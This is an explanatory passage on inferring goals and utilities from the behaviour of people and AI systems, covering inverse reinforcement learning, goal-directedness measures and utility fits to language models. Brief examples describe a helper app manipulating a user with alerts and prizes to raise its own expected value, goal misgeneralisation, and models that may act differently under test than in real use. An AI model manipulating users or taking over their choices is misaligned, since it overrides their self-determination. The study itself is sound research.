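Looking inside the agent can also help. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand that only one unlikely hand can beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites in this situation, but the calculations also differ, since one uses the cards and calls if the chance of winning is above 50%, while the other uses Bob's behaviour and calls if the chance is below 50%. Someone who could read Alice's thoughts as a program could tell which motive she had, provided they knew which parts of the program represented the cards, Bob and winning. Identifying those parts in a human brain is itself a hard problem.

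### Learning the decision rule from data

A modeller can try to learn people's errors instead of specifying them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), using a neural network that takes a map and a reward and returns a policy. The network represents the person's decision rule, so the modeller can adjust the network to fit the person's behaviour, or hold it fixed and look for a reward that leads it to produce that behaviour.

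They assumed throughout that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This is not enough by itself, because someone who maximises R everywhere behaves exactly like someone who minimises −R everywhere. They therefore combined it with one of two further assumptions:

- The modeller knows the reward in some tasks. The network learns the decision rule from those tasks, and the modeller then uses it to infer the rewards in the others.
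- The person is close to optimal. The network first learns to imitate a simulated optimal agent, and the modeller then adjusts the rule and the rewards together.

The tests used simulated agents on small grids in which seven squares carried a positive or negative reward. Six agents had no noise: one was optimal, two discounted hyperbolically (one naive, one sophisticated), one looked only a few steps ahead, and two overestimated or underestimated the chance that a move would go as planned. The other six were versions of these with Boltzmann noise. To score a method, Shah and colleagues planned optimally for the reward the method had inferred and measured what share of the highest possible true reward this plan earned. The table shows the average results for each group.

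| Method | Agents without noise | Agents with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming optimal choice | 87% | 47% |
| Network, assuming Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% |
| Network, rule learned from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network, rule and rewards learned together | 87% | 86% |
| Exact planner, assuming near-optimal choice | 96% | 48% |

Across all twelve agents, the two learning methods averaged 89.5% and 86.4%, compared with 79.7% for the Boltzmann assumption and 67.0% for the assumption of optimal choice. But for the six agents without noise, learning the rule did no better than assuming optimal choice with the same network, even though five of them were biased. Shah and colleagues suggest that an agent that eventually reaches the best square reveals where that square is, whatever route it takes. Learning helped most with noisy hyperbolic discounters. When the rewards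 in some tasks were known, it scored about 99% for these agents, compared with 75–77% for the Boltzmann assumption.

The exact planner did better than every network without noise. Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning the bias is much smaller than the loss from replacing exact planning with an approximate network. Better networks could reduce that loss.

Methods that learn a person's planning rule still need assumptions. When the network learned the rule and the rewards together without first imitating an optimal agent, the score fell to 2.6%, as we would expect from the impossibility result. Assuming that the rewards are known in some tasks requires someone to have already found out what the person wanted in those tasks. A person may also plan differently at work and on the road, so a rule learned in one setting may be wrong in the other.

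### An agent that is still learning

A person may also choose badly because she hasn't yet found out what she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before discovering that she likes thrillers. A recommendation system records what she watches but not how much she enjoys it.

In one version of their model, the person is a *no-regret* learner. This means that her total shortfall compared with always taking the best action, f(T), grows more slowly than the number of choices T. If f(T) is √T, she loses at most 10 points over 100 choices and 100 points over 10,000, so her average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. An observer can then predict that her best action is whatever she did last. When each reward lies between 0 and 1 and she faces the same situation every time, the observer's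 predictions have a total shortfall of at most

1 + f(T)

With several states, the observer remembers her last action in each, and the 1 becomes the number of states.

The observer can't learn the rest of her reward function, however. If she takes route A from the first day and never changes, A may be the only route she likes, or she may like all of them equally. In both cases she has no regret, so no method can distinguish the two.

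The other version assumes that the learner follows the Boltzmann rule and that her reward estimates converge on the true rewards. The observer can then recover the reward differences from how often she takes each action, as in the calculation from the commuter's ten mornings. If the learner's errors add up to about √T, so do the observer's, apart from a logarithmic factor, and the average error shrinks towards zero. The observer must know beta, and the guarantee weakens when the learner very rarely takes one of the actions.

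These guarantees avoid the impossibility result by assuming that mistakes fade. That seems reasonable for films, but a commuter who never reconsiders her route loses two minutes every day for years, and the observer will conclude that she likes A best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also acknowledge that knowing only the best action may not be very useful, since a helper may want a reward that still gives good results in a new environment.

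### What a known bias can reveal

If the modeller does know the decision rule, a biased person's preferences can be easier to infer than an optimal person's. Suppose the commuter cares only about time, and the modeller wants to know whether a minute is worth 1 or 3 points to her. If she chooses optimally, she takes B every morning in both cases, so the modeller can't tell from her choices which value is right. If she follows the Boltzmann rule with a known beta of 0.5, the odds of B against A are 2.7 to 1 in the first case and 20 to 1 in the second, and a few weeks of commuting will usually be enough to tell.

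*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) proved that in some environments an optimal agent's policy reveals nothing about its reward, while a biased agent's policy identifies the reward exactly. The paper also simulated a driver merging into traffic, who had one of four possible rewards and planned three, five or seven steps ahead. With seven steps, the driver behaved much the same under all four rewards, and the inference gave the true reward a probability of about 25%, no better than a guess. With three steps, a driver who put enough weight on speed overtook the car in front by going off the road, while the others merged normally, and the probability of the true reward rose to about 50%.

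In small random environments, Chan and colleagues found that seven of the eight kinds of irrationality they compared could be more informative than optimal choice. The exception was a bias modelled on prospect theory. But they used the most informative strength of each bias, and many other strengths made inference worse.

The advantage disappears if the modeller gets the bias wrong. When Chan and colleagues assumed Boltzmann rationality for agents with other biases, the results could be worse than keeping the prior. In one example, a short-sighted agent walks to a nearby reward because it can't see a larger one further away. A modeller who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the distant reward can't be much larger.

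Knowing the kind of bias but not its strength often worked much better than assuming Boltzmann rationality, and so did modelling one kind of short-sightedness as another. Peysakhovich's dieting agent shows that a rough model of the bias isn't always enough. Chan and colleagues also used simulated agents, partly because nobody knows a real person's true reward.

### Predicting and helping

None of this matters to the colleague who wants a lift, because every pair in the table gives the same policy. Whichever pair is right, he should wait on A on ordinary mornings. A policy model avoids the problem because it never splits the policy into a rule and a reward. Modellers may still use an inferred reward in new environments, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports for self-driving vehicles. If their goal is prediction, the reward only has to forecast behaviour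 well, which they can check on held-out data.

A navigation app meant to help her will, if it copies her policy perfectly, drive her along A on ordinary mornings, as she would have done. To do better, it has to depart from her policy, and for that it needs a model of which of her choices are mistakes. Suggesting B helps her if she takes A out of habit, but not if she takes it for the bakery. Christiano argues that the model of mistakes is therefore the central part of such a system, and that the usual way of improving a model, making it more accurate, gives no guidance on how to build it.

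The difficulty grows when the helper can influence her. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a system that shows people manipulative adverts and concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. A complete policy includes her responses to such adverts, so it correctly predicts the purchase but doesn't show whether the advert helped her.

A helper that is unsure of her goals may even gain, by its own estimate, from changing her behaviour. Suppose the app can either leave her alone, which is worth 10 points to her, or use alerts and prizes to get her to collect tokens on the way to work. The app gives a 95% probability to the theory that she cares only about the drive, in which case collecting tokens would make it slightly worse and she would get 9 points. It gives 5% to the theory that she would then want the tokens, which are so easy to collect that she would get 40 points. The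 expected value of getting her to collect tokens is 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 40 = 10.55 points, which is more than 10, so the app chooses that option.

Even without the second theory, the app has a reason to take over whenever it infers that she chooses badly, because it can choose better routes for her. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their framework does not yet capture self-determination, so it can't represent what she loses if she would rather choose her own way to work.

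## Modelling artificial agents by their policies

A modeller can run a route-planning program a thousand times from the same state, or run copies side by side. She can also change one detail, such as closing route A, and run it again. The commuter drives to work only once a day, and nobody can replay a morning to see what she would have done with route A closed. A modeller can also ask a language model the same question in a thousand separate conversations, none of which affects the others. The developers of an AI system often also know the reward they used to train it.

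### Why the training reward may not be the goal

In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts a program's parameters so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. The algorithm receives the reward, and the program doesn't need to represent it. The program only has to produce well-rewarded actions in the situations that come up during training.

Suppose a route planner learns in a city where the motorway is the fastest road on every training trip. A program that minimises travel time and a program that always takes the motorway earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't determine which one the planner learns. Their routes differ only when the motorway is jammed. Researchers use the term *goal misgeneralisation* for cases where a system pursues the wrong goal in new situations. The training reward is therefore one candidate for the system's goal, and the modeller has to test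 it like any other.

Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their judgements, and the language model learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) warn against confusing this reward model with the language model's own values.

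Researchers have also tried to infer rewards from trained models. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) applies IRL to language models trained on human feedback, and reports that the extracted rewards agree closely with human judgements. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) use IRL mainly to train language models, and extract rewards in the process.

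A recovered reward is weaker evidence of a goal than it may seem. Training of this kind usually penalises the model for moving away from its original policy τ, in the same way that the anchored search in Diplomacy penalised moves that people rarely make. The best policy π is then proportional to τ × exp(R/λ), which we can rearrange to

R(a) = λ × ln(π(a)/τ(a)) + a constant

If training raises the probability of one answer from 10% to 40% and lowers that of another from 20% to 10%, the formula gives the first answer a reward 2.08λ higher than the second. But it gives a reward for any two policies that allow the same answers, even if the second policy came from training on random text. So the reward describes what training changed, whether or not the model pursues anything.

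### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a practical test for when to describe something in terms of goals. Taking the *intentional stance* towards a system means treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will do what such an agent would do. According to *The Intentional Stance*, a set of Lancaster University course notes, a system counts as an intentional system if taking this stance is the most efficient way to predict it successfully, whether or not it "really" has beliefs. The alternative used throughout this subject is to describe the system as a mapping from inputs to actions.

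*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, while a desire to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, since the rule "heat when it is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. Although the policy network in the Go program AlphaGo chooses moves without any search, it is simpler to describe by its goal, because "it wants to win at Go" is short and a full account of how it chooses moves is a huge list of numbers.

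Orseau and colleagues turned this comparison into a calculation. They give equal prior probability to "the system is an agent" and "the system is a device", so after observing its actions,

P(agent | actions) = P(actions | agent) / (P(actions | agent) + P(actions | device))

In their test, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent heads for one of the balloons and takes a best step towards it with an unknown probability. A device reacts only to its last move and to what is directly in front of it.

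Suppose the triangle moves ten squares to the right through empty space, straight towards one balloon and away from the others. The device model has to learn which of four moves follows this situation. It starts with one imaginary count for each move, so it gives the ten moves a probability of 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 and so on up to 10/13, which comes to 1/286. The agent model only has to learn how reliably the triangle approaches its goal, which gives 1/2 × 2/3 and so on up to 10/11, or 1/11. One balloon in four is the right one, so the agent model gives the ten moves a probability of 1/4 × 1/11, or 1/44. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore 87%.

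The answer depends on which goals the modeller considers. With 100 possible goals, only one of which lies straight ahead, the agent model gives the same ten moves a probability of 1/1,100, and the probability that the triangle is an agent is only 21%.

For longer paths, Orseau and colleagues report each model's total log loss over the path.

| Path | Device | Agent | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
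| 25 steps in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | almost 0% |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 99.9% |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | almost 100% |
| 100 random steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 8% |

The third path shows that an agent doesn't have to be efficient. The last path shows a limit of the method, which always selects one of two descriptions, even when both predict badly. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. When the modellers assumed that agents keep a single goal, the device model explained this path far better than the agent model (64.5 against 92.1). When they allowed agents to switch goals, the agent model explained it much better, with a score of 30.3.

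Another difficulty is that if the device model includes every possible program, one of them contains a general planner. Any agent can then also be written as a device, with a program that is longer by a fixed amount however long one watches the agent. The impossibility result for preferences rests on similar reasoning. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take long to run, which increases the penalty on a device that contains a planner.

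### A measure of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much a goal helps to predict a system, compared with guessing at random. For a single decision, their measure is

goal-directedness = highest average log probability of the system's actions under a Boltzmann policy for the goal, over all values of beta − log(1/number of actions)

In their example, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right with equal probability, and it walks towards the cheese 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1. The Boltzmann policy fits best at a beta of 0.69, where it also predicts 80%. Its average log probability is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing has an average log probability of ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always reaches the cheese has a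 goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum for one decision between two options.

Fitting beta separately for each goal keeps the reward's scale from affecting the score. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since a negative beta predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because such consistent avoidance is unlikely to be an accident, but mention that one could give the score a minus sign.

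A mouse that always goes left scores 0 for the goal of obtaining cheese and 0.69 for the goal of being on the left. If the modeller allows a goal for every possible habit, every perfectly predictable system gets the maximum score.

The measure also doesn't compare the goal with a plain policy model. A table that gives an 80% probability of moving towards the cheese predicts the first mouse exactly as well as the goal does, and also beats random guessing by 0.19. To choose between them, the modeller needs a situation the table doesn't cover, such as a wall between the mouse and the cheese.

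*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises MacDermott and colleagues' definition and argues that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. Orseau and colleagues would partly agree, since they call their probability subjective. This subjectivity is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rank all AI systems on one scale. It is acceptable for a modeller who only wants to know which of two descriptions better predicts a particular system, provided she states which goals and devices she compared.

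### Fitting utilities to language models

Mazeika and colleagues looked for goals in language models by asking them to choose. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 models say which of two they would prefer, answering only "A" or "B". They asked each question in both orders, then fitted a utility for each outcome with an average μ and a variance σ². The probability that a model prefers x to y is

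P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 0.6 and both variances are 0.25, this is 80%.

A single set of utilities predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. Preference cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1% of triples in the largest models, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. Simple probes could also read the utilities from the larger models' internal activations. Some of the preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's estimated utilities implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life.

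As with people, consistency alone is weak evidence of a goal, because a model that always picked the outcome with the longer description would also have no cycles in its preferences. Some of the preferences depend on the format of the question. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same countries, with and without a neutral option. Without it, GPT-4o ranked some countries above others, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. When "no preference" was available, GPT-4o chose it for every pair.

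In the same study, five models answered opinion survey questions from 15 countries. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of the full text, often moved their answers by more than the typical difference between countries. When the models compared cover letters for a job, asking them to give reasons first also changed their preferences.

The neutral answers don't prove that GPT-4o values all lives equally, because its training may have made "no preference" the standard reply to such questions, while forced choices reveal a small preference. A policy model can represent both results by including the answer format in the state. A utility function fitted only to forced choices will wrongly predict that GPT-4o expresses a ranking when it can abstain.

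A consistent ranking also doesn't guarantee consistent amounts. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, studied language models that estimate what a person would pay for things. If a model estimates that someone would pay $12 for a mug and $8 for a pen, it should also estimate that they would pay $4 to swap the pen for the mug. The models' answers were not consistent in this way, and Ford and colleagues conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarise them. The models were judging other people's preferences, so the result doesn't directly contradict Mazeika and colleagues, but it is a reason to be cautious about exchange rates such as ten lives for one.

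### From choices to actions

If a fitted utility represents a goal, it should predict more than answers to similar questions. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, but their answers were still statements about hypothetical choices.

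Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the utilities affect the quality of a model's work. They first repeated the choice experiment with seven more recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and translated texts from Chinese. Each prompt said that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the work won a competition. The outcome was either high or low in that model's ranking. Three other language models judged which piece was better without seeing the outcome.

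| Comparison | Wins for the first version, without ties |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to do well against no urging | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class" against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The 95% interval for the first row runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any effect of the models' preferences on quality was small. The other rows make it less plausible that the effect was small because the models couldn't write any better or because they ignored the stated outcome. Urging them improved their work, and a harmful outcome made it worse.

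Many of the low-ranked outcomes still saved lives, and an agent that loses nothing by trying harder would do its best for any good cause. Urging would make no difference to such an agent, but it did to these models. The models may also have treated the sponsor as fictional. Even so, the fitted utilities would not have improved a forecast of the quality of the work.

Preferences between tasks seem to have more practical effect, at least on which task a model does. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models from 10 providers chose between two tasks and then had to start on the one they picked. The models tended to choose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. Generally more capable models showed a larger difference and chose more consistently.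 The models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Based on the fitted scores, they would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time.

Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives don't easily explain many of these preferences. For example, nearly all the models preferred "leisure" questions, which the researchers made by letting models write whatever they liked and then constructing questions that those texts would answer well. A simpler explanation, from a plain policy model, is that a model tends to choose questions whose answers it is already likely to write. The choices are real and useful for prediction, but describing them as a taste for leisure doesn't improve the predictions.

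### Pursuing a goal set by the user

A language model agent usually receives its goal in the prompt. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate how hard a model pursues such a goal from how able it is. They define

goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) / (best return with its capabilities − random return)

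In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks, and could first measure the blocks any number of times with a noisy instrument. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, and a separate test shows that the model measures well enough to reach 17 cm. If it builds towers of 16.5 cm, its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 75%. A model that is poor at measuring can still score 100% if its towers are as tall as its measuring ability allows.

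Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The models ranked similarly across four tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something general about them.

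The researchers queried these models in March and April 2025, and much more capable ones have appeared since. They also couldn't test reasoning models systematically, because those models often made up the environment's replies. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, so a low score may reflect that competing goal rather than a general weakness at pursuing goals.

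### Testing where the descriptions disagree

To decide between a goal model and a plain policy model, the modeller fits both to the same behaviour and then creates inputs on which their predictions differ.

Both models predict that the route planner will take the motorway on every ordinary trip. Suppose that when the motorway is jammed, the goal model gives the other road a probability of 90% and the plain model gives it 10%. The modeller writes these forecasts down, then runs the program on 20 such trips and sees it leave the motorway on 18 of them. The goal model has a log loss of 0.33 and the plain model 2.08.

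If the modeller adds traffic to the plain model's state and refits it, it will predict jams as well as the goal model does. She then needs another change, such as a closed bridge or a different city, to tell the two models apart. The goal model is the better description if it keeps predicting in advance how behaviour responds to such changes, while the plain model needs new data for each. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) uses a related definition of agency from Kenton and colleagues, under which a system is an agent if it would change its policy on learning that its actions affected the world differently.

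When a prediction based on an agent's goal fails, the agent may still have that goal but lack the ability to act on it. For example, a route planner may aim to avoid a traffic jam but be unable to read the traffic report. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore tests an agent's capabilities before changing its environment. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour. A model that assumes the agent only pursues its stated goal would not predict that effect.

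How well a goal description works can also depend on the type of behaviour. For Zhou and Ackerman's models, it works well for choices between outcomes but fails for the quality of written work. A modeller could reasonably use fitted utilities for the choices and a plain policy model for the writing.

### Contexts missing from the sample

Suppose the route planner takes a toll road when the driver pays with a company card and otherwise minimises travel time. If drivers use a company card on one trip in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 trips has a 90% chance of containing no such trip. If it contains none, neither model will include the exception, and comparing them on traffic jams won't reveal it.

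If 1,000 sampled trips contain no exceptions, we can be 95% confident only that exceptions make up less than about 0.3% of trips. At a million trips a day, that could still be nearly 3,000 exceptions a day. This limit holds only if later trips resemble the sampled ones. If a new customer gives all its employees company cards, the exception suddenly becomes common, and every copy of the program behaves the same way.

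A language model's behaviour can depend on the test itself. A model that answers "A" or "B" to an obviously hypothetical question may act differently when it has tools and a real user. Zhou and Ackerman's invented competition might also have failed to trigger preferences that would matter elsewhere. Sampling from records of actual use helps, as does varying details that shouldn't matter, such as the user's employer or the date.

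Modellers can also look inside the system. The 2026 evaluation used probes to check whether the agent's internal numbers contained information relevant to its goal, both before and after it reasoned. But probes of Maia-2 showed that a network can encode a fact without acting on it. Modellers also have to decide in advance what to probe for. For example, a modeller who probes the route planner only for travel times will find them but learn nothing about the company card.
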